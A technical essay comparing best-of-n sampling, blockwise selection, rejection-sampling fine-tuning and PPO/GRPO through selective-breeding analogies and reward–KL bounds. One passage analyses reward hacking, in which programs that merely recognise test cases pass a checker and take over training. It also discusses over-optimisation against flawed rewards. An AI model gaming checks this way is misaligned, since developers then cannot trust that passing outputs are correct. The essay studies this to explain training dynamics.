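Best-of-n on whole outputs cannot recombine candidates, for example by joining the opening of one to the ending of another. The base model does combine ideas from many sources as it writes, but its output probabilities already reflect those combinations.

An asexual population without mutation is a closer biological model. *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population* (Barton and Sachdeva, 2024) analyses such a population, starting with N individuals that differ in fitness. Offspring are exact copies of their parents, and an individual's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(z), where z is its log fitness. Eventually every individual descends from the same founder, so the total gain is that founder's advantage over the original mean. The gain cannot exceed the fittest founder's advantage, which grows with N just as best-of-n's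 gain grows with n.

Real asexual populations usually gain less than this, because even very fit individuals may leave no descendants. In simulations with 40,000 founders and normally distributed z, the winner was on average 2.1 standard deviations above the original mean under the weakest selection and 3.7 under the strongest, compared with about 4.2 for the fittest founder. Best-of-n always returns its highest scorer, so it corresponds to the ideal case in which the fittest founder always wins.

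### Selecting part by part

Blockwise best-of-n can reach rare outputs with far fewer draws, because it selects several times while the text is being written. In the solution with 20 steps, the base model gets each step right half of the time. If the program draws eight candidates for each step, at least one is correct with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. If it can also always recognise a correct candidate, it gets all 20 steps right with probability 92%. This takes as much generated text as drawing eight complete solutions, but the chance that at least one of those eight would be correct is only about eight in a million.

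Scoring an unfinished text is the hard part. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a prefix scorer, a network that predicts the average final reward if the base model continues from the text so far. The paper tries two ways of training it. The first trains the scorer on complete base model outputs to predict each output's final reward from every point in the text. The second, CD-Q, trains the score at each point to match the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At the end of the text, the target is the true reward.

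In Mudgal and colleagues' first experiment, the reward was the length of the response, which is easy to measure and free of noise. Blockwise selection with CD-Q and six candidates per block achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. For helpful and harmless dialogue and for summarization, blockwise selection improved on the base model but didn't match best-of-n at the same divergence. The scorer's lower accuracy may explain this. On complete dialogue responses, it agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

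*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger benefit on dialogue. Its evaluation scored responses on several objectives and compared methods by worst-case reward. For responses of up to 256 tokens, choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block did better than best-of-16, which generates four times as much text.

That comparison doesn't hold the KL divergence fixed. With 16 blocks and four candidates for each, the upper bound on the divergence is 16 × 0.64, or about 10 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Blockwise selection saves draws partly by moving further from the base model, where errors in the reward can do more harm. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. Longer blocks reduce the saving, which disappears when there is only one block and the method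 becomes ordinary best-of-n.

A better base distribution reduces the number of candidates needed. When Mudgal and colleagues applied the same prefix scorer to a model already fine-tuned with DPO, eight candidates per block gave about the same win rate and total divergence as 32 with the original model.

In breeding terms, blockwise selection adds new variation but no recombination. The chosen opening is the only parent of the next set of candidates, and the base model supplies variation by writing new continuations, much as mutation does in an asexual line. Selection can discard an opening that could have led to the best answer, because the prefix score is an average over the base model's continuations. An opening that leads to a perfect answer (worth 1) one time in ten and otherwise to a worthless one (worth 0) scores 0.1, so it loses to an opening that always leads to an answer worth 0.5.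 Best-of-n on whole outputs, with enough draws and an accurate reward, would have found the perfect answer.

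## Training the model on its selected outputs

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so its gains don't accumulate across requests. To keep a gain, a developer has to use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the selected outputs.

### The procedure

One round has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the current model for each prompt in a training set.
2. Score every output with a reward model or a checker.
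3. Keep the highest scorer for each prompt, or every output above a cut-off.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept outputs, adjusting the weights so that each token becomes more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The developer can then repeat the round with the new model. Step 3 is the selection and step 4 is the inheritance.

STaR (2022) taught a model to reason by fine-tuning it on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. In 2023, RAFT fine-tuned on the outputs that a reward model scored highest, and ReST raised the score cut-off between fine-tuning passes. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 chat models on best-of-n outputs the same year. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 of the training examples for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion models and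 shows that keeping a fixed fraction of the samples targets the usual KL-regularised objective with a reshaped reward.

Keeping every correct output biases the training set towards easy prompts. With ten draws per prompt in each round, a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time contributes nine examples per round on average, while a question with a 1% success rate contributes an average of one every ten rounds. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this bias to giving every prompt the same number of draws. Keeping at most one output per prompt reduces the bias, but the harder question still yields an example in fewer than one round in ten.

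### Heritability as retention

Heritability equals R/S, the response divided by the selection differential, and the same ratio works for a trained model:

retention = (trained model's mean reward − base mean) / (best-of-n's mean reward − base mean)

All three means should come from prompts outside the training set, because a model could memorise the winning outputs for the training prompts. Multiplying retention by the slope of true quality on reward doesn't reliably forecast the gain in true quality, because a model may learn some features of the winners, such as their length, more easily than others.

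Gui and colleagues provide figures for a ratio of this kind, with win rates in place of mean rewards. Best-of-8 beats a single base output 8/9 of the time, or 88.9%. Their Pythia model, trained to imitate best-of-8 on dialogue, won about 85% of the time with one draw. A model that had learned nothing would win 50%, so

retention ≈ (85 − 50) / (88.9 − 50) ≈ 0.90

Best-of-n itself would need between five and six draws to win 85% of comparisons. The same reward model ranked the training examples and judged the comparisons, so the 85% figure measures reward rather than true quality.

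That result came from their own training method, BoNBoN. When they fine-tuned on the best-of-8 outputs alone, as in the four steps above, the model was only marginally better than the base. In theory, plain fine-tuning with unlimited data reproduces best-of-n exactly, but it learns slowly, probably because winners and losers share most of their features. A model trained only on winners therefore spends much of its training on what it already does.

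BoNBoN adds a comparison between the best and worst of the n outputs. Best-of-n gives an output at quantile u a log-weight of log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so their log-weights differ on average by

(n − 1) · [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)]

For n = 8, the target gap between the better and worse outputs is 18.15 nats. Training moves the model's log-probabilities, relative to the base model's, towards that gap. An objective that only compares the two outputs lets the model make both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that this tended to shift probability to very long responses. Keeping some plain imitation in the objective prevents this shift.

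*BOND* attributes the weakness of plain imitation to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on winners minimises KL(best-of-n‖model), which is large if the model gives little probability to outputs that best-of-n returns, but increases only modestly if the model puts probability elsewhere. The reverse, KL(model‖best-of-n), is large if the model produces outputs that best-of-n would seldom return. The researchers trained a T5 model to imitate best-of-8 on short news summaries. Minimising an equal mixture of the two divergences brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures and raised the reward about as much as minimising the reverse divergence alone, while plain imitation raised it less. Google DeepMind used a version of the method for several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

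Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only the reverse divergence. In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that a classifier would score as positive, using several methods at many strengths. They then looked for the runs that no other run beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Their method supplied 50% of these runs, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. When they used mean reward instead of win rate, their method again supplied 50%, and BoNBoN 7%. Models fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs alone, with n between 10 and 600, moved too far from the base model for the reward they gained. Retention, like heritability, depends on the conditions, so BoNBoN's 90% on one task is weak evidence of what it would retain on another.

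The second experiment tested whether the gain carries over to new subjects. A Pythia model was trained to imitate best-of-100 summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, then tested on new posts from the same forums and from others. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the summaries. For most methods and settings, the results were similar on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Best-of-100 still scored highest at every sampling temperature, and the model trained to imitate it came closest.

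### Why k rounds equal best-of-nᵏ

Suppose that imitation is perfect, so the trained model produces each output exactly as often as best-of-n returns it. Rank all outputs by reward, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and let L(y) be the probability that a base draw ranks no higher than y. For the first trained model, as for best-of-n, this probability is L(y)ⁿ. The second round repeats the step with this model in place of the base model:

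[L(y)ⁿ]ⁿ = L(y)^(n²)

After k rounds the probability is L(y)^(nᵏ), the same as for best-of-nᵏ sampling from the base model. These probabilities determine how often every output appears, so the two distributions are identical. Similarly, if a hundred players compete in ten groups of ten, the best of the group winners is the best of all hundred players.

BOND's repeated version relies on this identity. On the news summaries, the reward levelled off after a single distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising over repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4. At a given KL divergence, the repeated rounds and the single distillations achieved essentially the same reward, as the identity predicts.

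### Three rounds of best-of-10

Three perfect rounds of best-of-10 turn the base model into a model whose single draws match best-of-1,000. The rounds take 30 draws per training prompt, whereas best-of-1,000 takes 1,000 draws for every request. With 10,000 training prompts, the developer generates 300,000 outputs, as many as best-of-1,000 uses on 300 requests, and also has to train the model. The limits on what m draws can achieve still apply within each round, but later rounds draw from a better model.

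Ten rounds of best-of-2 are cheaper still, since 20 draws per prompt give best-of-1,024, though the developer has to fine-tune ten times.

The breeder's equation, R = h² · i · σ, gives the wrong total gain over several rounds if σ is held fixed. For a normal reward, best-of-10 has a selection intensity i of 1.539, and perfect imitation means h² = 1. With σ fixed, the equation gives a gain of 3 × 1.539 = 4.62 standard deviations over three rounds, but the exact gain is 3.24. Best-of-n would need about 300,000 draws to gain 4.62 standard deviations.

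| Round | Equivalent to | Standard deviation before the round | Gain if σ stays at 1 | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-10 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | Best-of-100 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Best-of-1,000 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| Total | | | 4.62 | 3.24 |

Most of the difference comes from lost variance. The best of ten draws varies much less than a single draw, so after one round the reward has only 0.34 of its original variance, and the next ten draws differ less from one another. Multiplying 1.539 by the actual standard deviation before each round and adding the results gives 3.10. The remaining 0.14 of the difference comes from the shape of the distribution, because best-of-10 rewards have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. The equation R = h²S is exact in every round if the developer remeasures S each time.

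Selective breeding also reduces variance, an effect named after the statistician Michael Bulmer, who analysed it in 1971. Selected parents resemble one another, so their families differ less than families in an unselected herd. But each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which for a trait that depends on many genes regenerates half of the original genetic variance every generation. If the trait were fully heritable and every parent were the best of ten, the variance would be 0.5 + 0.34/2 = 0.67 of the original after one generation and would settle near 0.60. Three generations would gain about 4.0 of the original standard deviations, and each later generation about 1.2. A model that perfectly imitates its selected outputs copies them whole, so nothing restores its variance and its gains keep shrinking.

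Selection can reduce or increase the variance of the reward, depending on the reward's tail. If the reward is exponential, one round of best-of-10 raises the variance to 1.55 times the original. Three rounds gain 6.49 standard deviations, more than the 5.79 predicted by the constant-variance formula. With a pass/fail checker and a base success rate of 30%, one round raises the rate to 97.2%, so later rounds can add very little.

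The KL divergence from the base model grows faster than the sum of the steps between rounds. Each new model is 1.40 nats from the one before it, which adds up to 4.21 nats over three rounds, but the third model is 5.91 nats from the base model. A developer who checks only the divergence between successive models will underestimate how far the final one has moved from the base model.

Repetition also allows over-optimisation with little compute. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, best-of-10 improved true quality by 0.82 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 by only 0.35, so the second and third rounds of best-of-10 would undo more than half of the first round's gain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) proves, for a related form of retraining, that the true reward keeps rising as long as it covaries positively with the reward used for selection.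 (The proof uses the exponentials of both rewards.) This covariance is calculated over the current model's outputs, which change between rounds, so a reward that worked in the first round can fail in the fifth.

### Drift, mutation and generalisation

Real training departs from perfect imitation in several ways, one of which closely resembles genetic drift, the random change in a herd's genes that occurs when only a limited number of animals breed. Suppose that 2% of the surviving solutions to a type of problem use an unusual method and the developer keeps 100 of them. The chance that none of those kept uses the method is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Even without selection, if a model reproduced the m kept examples in exactly their proportions, the chance that two of its outputs used different methods would be multiplied on average by 1 − 1/m each round. With ten examples kept per round, an average of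 73% of this measure of diversity would remain after three rounds.

Genetic drift describes changes in the training set better than changes in the model. A herd loses any gene variant that no parent carries, barring a new mutation, but the model still assigns some probability to a method that is missing from the training set, and examples from other prompts may help preserve it.

"Mutation" is a loose name for imitation errors and a misleading one for generalisation. Like mutations, imitation errors introduce things that none of the selected outputs contained. But a mutation starts in one animal, whereas the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so one learned error can appear in thousands of answers at once. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, while a network's errors and generalisation are both systematic, and the generalisation can be useful. The summariser trained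 on relationship posts also improved on other subjects, but selecting cattle on one farm does not improve the cattle on another. The transmission term of the Price equation includes both errors and generalisation without implying a mechanism.

### Why diversity falls

Selection alone necessarily narrows the range of rewards, but not necessarily the range of texts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that repeatedly retraining a model only on curated outputs raises its expected reward and drives the variance of the reward to zero. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) shows that the model's distribution converges to the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided these had positive probability at the start.

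With a pass/fail checker, the limiting distribution keeps every correct solution in its original relative proportion, so a model that imitated it perfectly would lose none of the variety among correct answers. If a reward model instead gives every text a different score, only the highest-scoring text remains in the limit.

Experiments that use automatic answer checkers show a greater loss of diversity. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, with RAFT++, a refinement of RAFT that trains only on correct ones. The model trained with RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell much more quickly. Its progress then slowed, and the GRPO model overtook it. The researchers suggest that wrong answers help keep the model exploring.

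*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) offers a mechanism in which RAFT's gradient multiplies each reasoning step by 1 + log p, where p is the model's own probability for that step, so steps that are already likely get a larger push. The factor comes from differentiating the sampling probabilities as well as the log-probabilities. Developers who fine-tune on a fixed set of selected outputs don't differentiate the sampling probabilities, so the mechanism may not explain the losses they see. The paper proposes discarding correct solutions that the model already produces often, which leaves the rarer ones to train on.

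Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition, without using the correct answers. The training method, TTRL, rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On those same problems, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%, so sixteen attempts solved no more problems than one. When they also rewarded unusual reasoning, pass@1 was 20.6% and pass@16 was 40.9%.

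TTRL trains with GRPO instead of imitation, and rewarding agreement directly discourages variety. The result is therefore stronger evidence about repeated selection for agreement among a model's own answers than about fine-tuning on solutions that passed a checker.

For several rounds, Llama 2's developers trained only on the best outputs of the latest model, and found that the model had become worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. They then added top outputs from earlier rounds to the training set, much as a breeder might return to stored seed.

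### Fine-tuning and best-of-n on bit strings

A developer with a limited number of examples can use them to train either the model that writes the outputs or a reward model that chooses among them. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) compares the two options in theory. In its setting, prompts and responses are binary strings, and a target rule determines the correct next bit. Fine-tuning uses m demonstrations. Best-of-n uses m base-model responses marked right or wrong to train a reward model, which then chooses among new candidates. Best-of-n also requires coverage, meaning that the base model has at least a fixed probability α of responding correctly to each prompt.

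The table shows their results when only the last bit of the response counts. T is the length of the response, and d measures the complexity of the set of rules the learner can represent.

| Situation | Fine-tuning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can represent the target rule, and the demonstrations follow it exactly | Error falls roughly as d · log T / m | Error falls roughly as d · T · log m / m |
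| The learner cannot represent the target rule | Can fail on every prompt, however large m is | Error levels off at a value that depends on the best available reward model |
| The learner can represent the target rule, but the demonstrations vary | Can need a number of examples proportional to T | No dependence on T, if the set of rules is finite |

In the first situation, fine-tuning has a large advantage on long responses, since log T is only 6.9 when T is 1,000. A demonstration contains every intermediate bit, while a mark on the last bit doesn't show which step went wrong. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot avoid the factor of T in general, however many candidates it draws. If the marks depend on the whole response, best-of-n's error also grows only with log T.

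Fine-tuning fails in the second situation because the model is trained to predict each bit from the correct earlier bits, but in use it has to predict from the bits it has generated itself. One early mistake can leave it with a sequence that training never covered. In the constructed example, the learner can represent a rule that gets every final bit right, but fine-tuning produces a different rule that predicts individual bits better and gets every final bit wrong.

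Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a checker for final answers resembles the third situation, where best-of-n has the advantage, because the selected outputs all have correct final answers but reach them by different steps. However, the theory assumes that best-of-n has a learned reward model and ignores the computation needed for n draws per request. After training, a fine-tuned model needs neither a reward model nor extra draws. The failures are constructed cases, which prove that fine-tuning can go wrong but not that it often does.

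A 2021 OpenAI experiment motivated the comparison. On the GSM8K maths problems, selecting among candidates with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that even the 175-billion-parameter model could not fit the solutions perfectly, which would put it outside the first situation. They expect fine-tuning to do better as models become able to represent more complex rules, especially for long responses. OpenAI had also briefly fine-tuned the model that wrote the candidates, which helped the verifier method by raising the chance of a correct candidate.

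## Policy-gradient training as selection, and its reward per unit of KL divergence

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO apply weak selection hundreds or thousands of times, each time among the outputs of the latest model, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies strong selection a few times.

### What one update does

Suppose that, for one prompt, the model is just a table with an adjustable number z(y) for each output, and that it produces y with probability q(y) in proportion to exp(z(y)). Raising z(y) a little changes the mean reward r̄ at the rate

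∂r̄/∂z(y) = q(y) · [r(y) − r̄]

A policy-gradient update changes each z(y) in proportion to this rate, so z(y) rises for outputs with above-average reward and falls for the rest. The rate includes the factor q(y) because the update relies on samples, and an output that the model rarely produces rarely appears in them.

GRPO estimates the average reward for a prompt from a small group of outputs. If it draws eight outputs and two pass the checker, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct output an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct output.

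### When the updates follow replicator dynamics

Biologists model continuous selection with the replicator equation, in which each type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. With reward as fitness, it is

dq(y)/dt = q(y) · [r(y) − r̄]

In a short step of length η, each output gets the weight 1 + η · [r(y) − r̄]. This is close to the proportional selection that Crow and Kimura found so much weaker than truncation. Over time the steps add up to

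q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(t · r(y))

which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. The mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the current outputs, as the statistician Ronald Fisher found for fitness under natural selection. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilt moves the curve without narrowing it, so the gains don't shrink as they do over repeated rounds of best-of-10.

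GRPO follows only a modified form of the replicator equation, according to *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of training with unreliable checkers. The paper groups a model's outputs into "modes", such as different methods of solving a problem, and treats each mode as one entry in the table. If each step maximises the average advantage minus a penalty of 1/η per nat of divergence from the previous model, the new probabilities are proportional to q(y) · exp(η · A(y)), where A is the advantage. For small steps, this update is the replicator equation.

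Without that penalty, the factor q(y) in the gradient changes the dynamics. Let b be the probability of a wrong output, and let the gap be the average advantage of correct outputs minus that of wrong ones. With only one correct mode and one wrong one,

db/dt = −η · [b(1 − b)]² · gap

whereas the replicator equation has b(1 − b) without the square. One factor of b(1 − b) comes from the gradient and the other from turning the table's numbers back into probabilities. When 99% of outputs are wrong, the extra factor makes progress about 100 times slower.

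When there are several correct modes, those with equal rewards keep their relative proportions under the replicator equation. GRPO's equation instead gives the most common correct mode the largest push, and Rad and colleagues show that this mode eventually displaces the other correct modes unless two or more are exactly tied as the most common.

They also use the equations to study checkers that make mistakes. Let J be the share of correct outputs that pass minus the share of wrong outputs that pass. The gap in advantage is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward, so the model should improve if J is positive and get worse if J is negative. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while adding errors to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

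Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, checker errors change the speed of learning but not its outcome, and that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates. Their equation implies a greater slowdown late in training. If the checker rejects a quarter of correct outputs and accepts a quarter of wrong ones, cutting the share of wrong outputs from 50% to 1% takes nearly five times as long as with a perfect checker.

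The conclusion about the outcome also depends on every wrong output having the same chance of passing. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of most wrong ones, but passes every program that merely recognises the test cases. At first these programs are rare and J is about 0.8. Under replicator dynamics their share grows fastest, and as they take over, J falls to −0.1.

### How training differs from best-of-n

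Best-of-n can't give any output a weight above n. In policy-gradient training, as in repeated rounds of fine-tuning, each update multiplies the weights from earlier updates, so an output's total weight can far exceed the number of draws in any one update.

Policy-gradient training also uses low-scoring outputs, which best-of-n discards. In the group of eight above, the six wrong answers together contribute as much to the update as the two correct ones, with the opposite sign.

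The largest difference is that a language model isn't a table. Its outputs all depend on the same weights, so an update also changes the probabilities of outputs that nobody sampled. To first order, the change in the log-probability of any output y′ is

η · average over sampled y of A(y) · ⟨∇log q(y), ∇log q(y′)⟩

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The product in angle brackets is positive when the same changes to the weights favour both outputs. Training on one correct proof can therefore make similar proofs likelier, including proofs of other theorems, but it can also spread a habit that has nothing to do with correctness. Best-of-n moves each output according to its reward alone.

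*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes a counterpart to this in natural selection. When several traits evolve together, the change in their averages is the slope of fitness on each trait, multiplied by the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Gradient methods also multiply a slope by a matrix, but the designer chooses the matrix. Plain gradient ascent uses the same step size for every parameter. The "natural gradient" uses a matrix based on how much each parameter changes the output probabilities, and for a table of outputs it gives the replicator equation.

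The Price equation accounts for the change under any of these methods, as it did for hitchhiking traits, but it doesn't show whether the update raised the reward efficiently.

### The most reward for a given KL divergence

Efficiency needs a standard of comparison, namely the highest mean reward that any distribution can reach within K nats of the base model. The exponential tilt achieves it. Write the tilt as

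t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base distribution, which must be finite. For any other distribution q, taking logarithms and averaging over q gives

KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖p) − (mean reward under q)/β + log Z

and therefore

mean reward under q = β · [KL(q‖p) + log Z − KL(q‖t)]

If β is set so that the tilt t has a KL divergence of exactly K nats from the base model, the tilt's mean reward is β · (K + log Z). No distribution q with a divergence of at most K has a higher mean reward, and one with a divergence of exactly K falls short by exactly β · KL(q‖t).

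Plotting the tilt's mean reward against its KL divergence for every β gives the reward–KL frontier. Its slope at each point is β, the extra reward per additional nat. For a normal reward with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean by σ²/β and has a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain in mean reward at divergence K is σ · √(2K).

The next table compares the methods at a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, which is the divergence of best-of-10 if no two outputs tie. Gains are in standard deviations of the reward. In the last row, scores cluster just below a maximum, with a long tail of low scores.

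| Reward distribution | Exponential tilt | Best-of-10 | Threshold keeping the top 24.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| Uniform | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Exponential | 2.71 | 1.93 | 1.40 |
| Exponential, reversed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Truncation gains the most for a given number of draws but the least of the three for a given divergence. It gives every output above the cut-off the same weight, 4.1. When the reward is normally distributed, the tilt gives a weight of 37 to an output three standard deviations above the mean and a weight of less than 1 to an output at the cut-off.

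That weight grows without limit as the reward increases. A method that uses m draws on average can't give any output a weight above m, a limit that doesn't apply to training. No finite number of draws can therefore reproduce the tilt of a normal reward exactly.

Best-of-n falls a little further short of the optimum when the KL budget is an average over many prompts. The best policy then uses the same β for every prompt, so it moves furthest from the base model where rewards vary most, whereas best-of-n moves equally far on every prompt if rewards are continuous. If rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, then at an average of 1.40 nats the best policy gains 1.87 points and best-of-10 gains 1.54, or 82% as much. When all prompts have the same standard deviation, best-of-10 achieves 92% of the best policy's gain.

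### The square-root bound and the exact gain

The square root in the normal case is also a ceiling for many other rewards. Mroueh proves that if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then any policy gains at most

√(2σ² · KL)

The earlier limit on best-of-n is a special case of this bound. The proof starts from the formula for the mean reward under q. Since KL(q‖t) can't be negative, the gain over the base mean is at most

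β · KL(q‖p) + β · log(average of exp[(r − base mean)/β])

for every β. The condition on the tails makes the second term at most σ²/(2β). The sum is then smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where it equals the bound.

Mroueh concludes that no training algorithm can exceed this bound, and that the way to raise it is to start from a base model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail. For tails between normal and exponential, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the divergence. In the exponential row of the table, this term raises the bound from 1.67 to 3.08 standard deviations, while the tilt achieves 2.71.

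Researchers at Apple have since given an exact expression for the optimal gain. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show, it is

gain = β · [KL(t‖p) + KL(p‖t)]

for any reward distribution for which the tilt exists. The derivation takes two lines. The tilt's definition makes r(y) equal to β · log[t(y)/p(y)] + β · log Z. Averaging this over the tilt gives β · KL(t‖p) + β · log Z, averaging it over the base distribution gives −β · KL(p‖t) + β · log Z, and subtracting one from the other gives the result.

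They then rewrite the gain as the covariance, over the base model's outputs, between the reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z. This covariance is the selection differential computed with the tilt's weights, and a developer can estimate it before any training, using only samples from the base model.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe the square-root bound as "non-achievable" and say that their result disproves square-root scaling. That is wrong for a normal reward. The tilt then gains σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), and putting this divergence into the bound gives

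√[2σ² · σ²/(2β²)] = σ²/β

which is exactly the gain. Their own formula agrees, because the two divergences in it are equal for a normal reward and add up to σ²/β². The rewards of real text can't be perfectly normal, but they can come close enough for the difference not to matter.

Their result shows that the square-root relation doesn't hold in general. A uniform reward gains 1.42 standard deviations at 1.40 nats, below the bound of 1.67. For small divergences, the optimal gain is close to √(2 · variance · KL) whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the tilt exists. The shape matters only when selection reaches the tail.

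### When best-of-n is optimal

In the last row of the table, best-of-10 and the tilt gain the same amount because they are the same distribution. Best-of-n gives an output at quantile u the weight n·u^(n−1), and the tilt gives it a weight proportional to exp(r/β). The two agree when

r = β · (n − 1) · log u + constant

which means that the reward's shortfall from its maximum follows an exponential distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when no two outputs have the same reward, this is the only case of exact equality. The match also needs infinitely many outputs. With d equally likely outputs and the same reward function, the divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which for n = 10 and d = 100 is less than 0.00002 nats.

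Best-of-n also matches the tilt when a pass/fail checker assigns the rewards. With only two possible rewards, both methods give every passing output one weight and every failing output another, and some value of β always makes the tilt's weights equal to those of best-of-n. For a question with a success rate of 30%, best-of-4 is the tilt with β = 0.50. On a single prompt with such a checker, therefore, no method can achieve a higher expected reward than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

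The general results need stronger assumptions. In 2024 Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the tilt become alike as outputs get longer, if every token is drawn independently from the same distribution and the reward is the sum of per-token rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the proof to cases where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum over pairs of neighbouring contexts of that length. Real rewards often don't add up in this way, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

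In both proofs, n grows exponentially with the length of the output. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs about 485 million draws. The divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the total divergence between the two distributions can keep growing.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M. It says that best-of-n, with n = exp(K), is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · [exp(2M/β) − 1] · exp(−K/2)

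nats from the tilt whose divergence from the base model is K. This looks as if it shrinks as K grows, but β has to fall at the same time. The tilt's divergence can't exceed 2M/β, so 2M/β is at least K, and the bound is at least √(2π) · (log n)/2 · (√n − 1/√n). That is 0.61 nats for n = 2 and 8.2 nats for n = 10, which is too loose to be useful. With a normal reward, best-of-10 is only 0.23 nats from the tilt that has the same divergence from the base model.

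Gui and colleagues compared methods by win rate instead of mean reward, assuming that outputs and rewards are continuous, and found best-of-n close to optimal. The uniform row of the table shows why, because the win rate is an average quantile and quantiles are uniformly distributed under the base model. At the KL divergence of best-of-10, the highest possible win rate is 90.95%, and best-of-10 achieves 90.91%. For best-of-2, the figures are 67.6% and 66.7%. Win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so best-of-10 can be almost optimal by win rate and still fall well short of the optimal mean reward when rewards are exponential.

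Soft best-of-n picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As β falls towards zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows with β fixed, it approaches the tilt. In the two-output example from the background section, the tilt with β = 0.5 returns the good output 88% of the time. Soft best-of-2 with the same β returns it 69% of the time and soft best-of-4 81%, while ordinary best-of-4 returns it 94% of the time. A developer can therefore get close to the tilt without training, but this takes more draws.

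### PPO and GRPO measured against the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far actual training falls below the frontier on two tasks. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a reward model of the same size trained on pairwise safety preferences. For summarisation, they used TL;DR, the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a Pythia reward model. They drew 10,000 outputs per prompt to estimate the frontier, with β between 0.01 and 10, and ran best-of-n for n up to 10,000. They also trained models with PPO and GRPO, 13 with each method for safety and 15 with each for summarisation, varying settings such as the KL penalty and the learning rate.

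Best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO were well below it throughout. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of divergences covered by the frontier.

| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimum | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

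The estimated frontier is less reliable at its right-hand end. The estimate reweights the 10,000 outputs in proportion to exp(r/β), so its mean reward is that of soft best-of-10,000 on the same batch. The estimated divergence is log 10,000 minus the entropy of those weights, so it can't exceed 9.21 nats. The BeaverTails curve stops at 9.14 nats, close to that limit, so its end reflects the number of samples.

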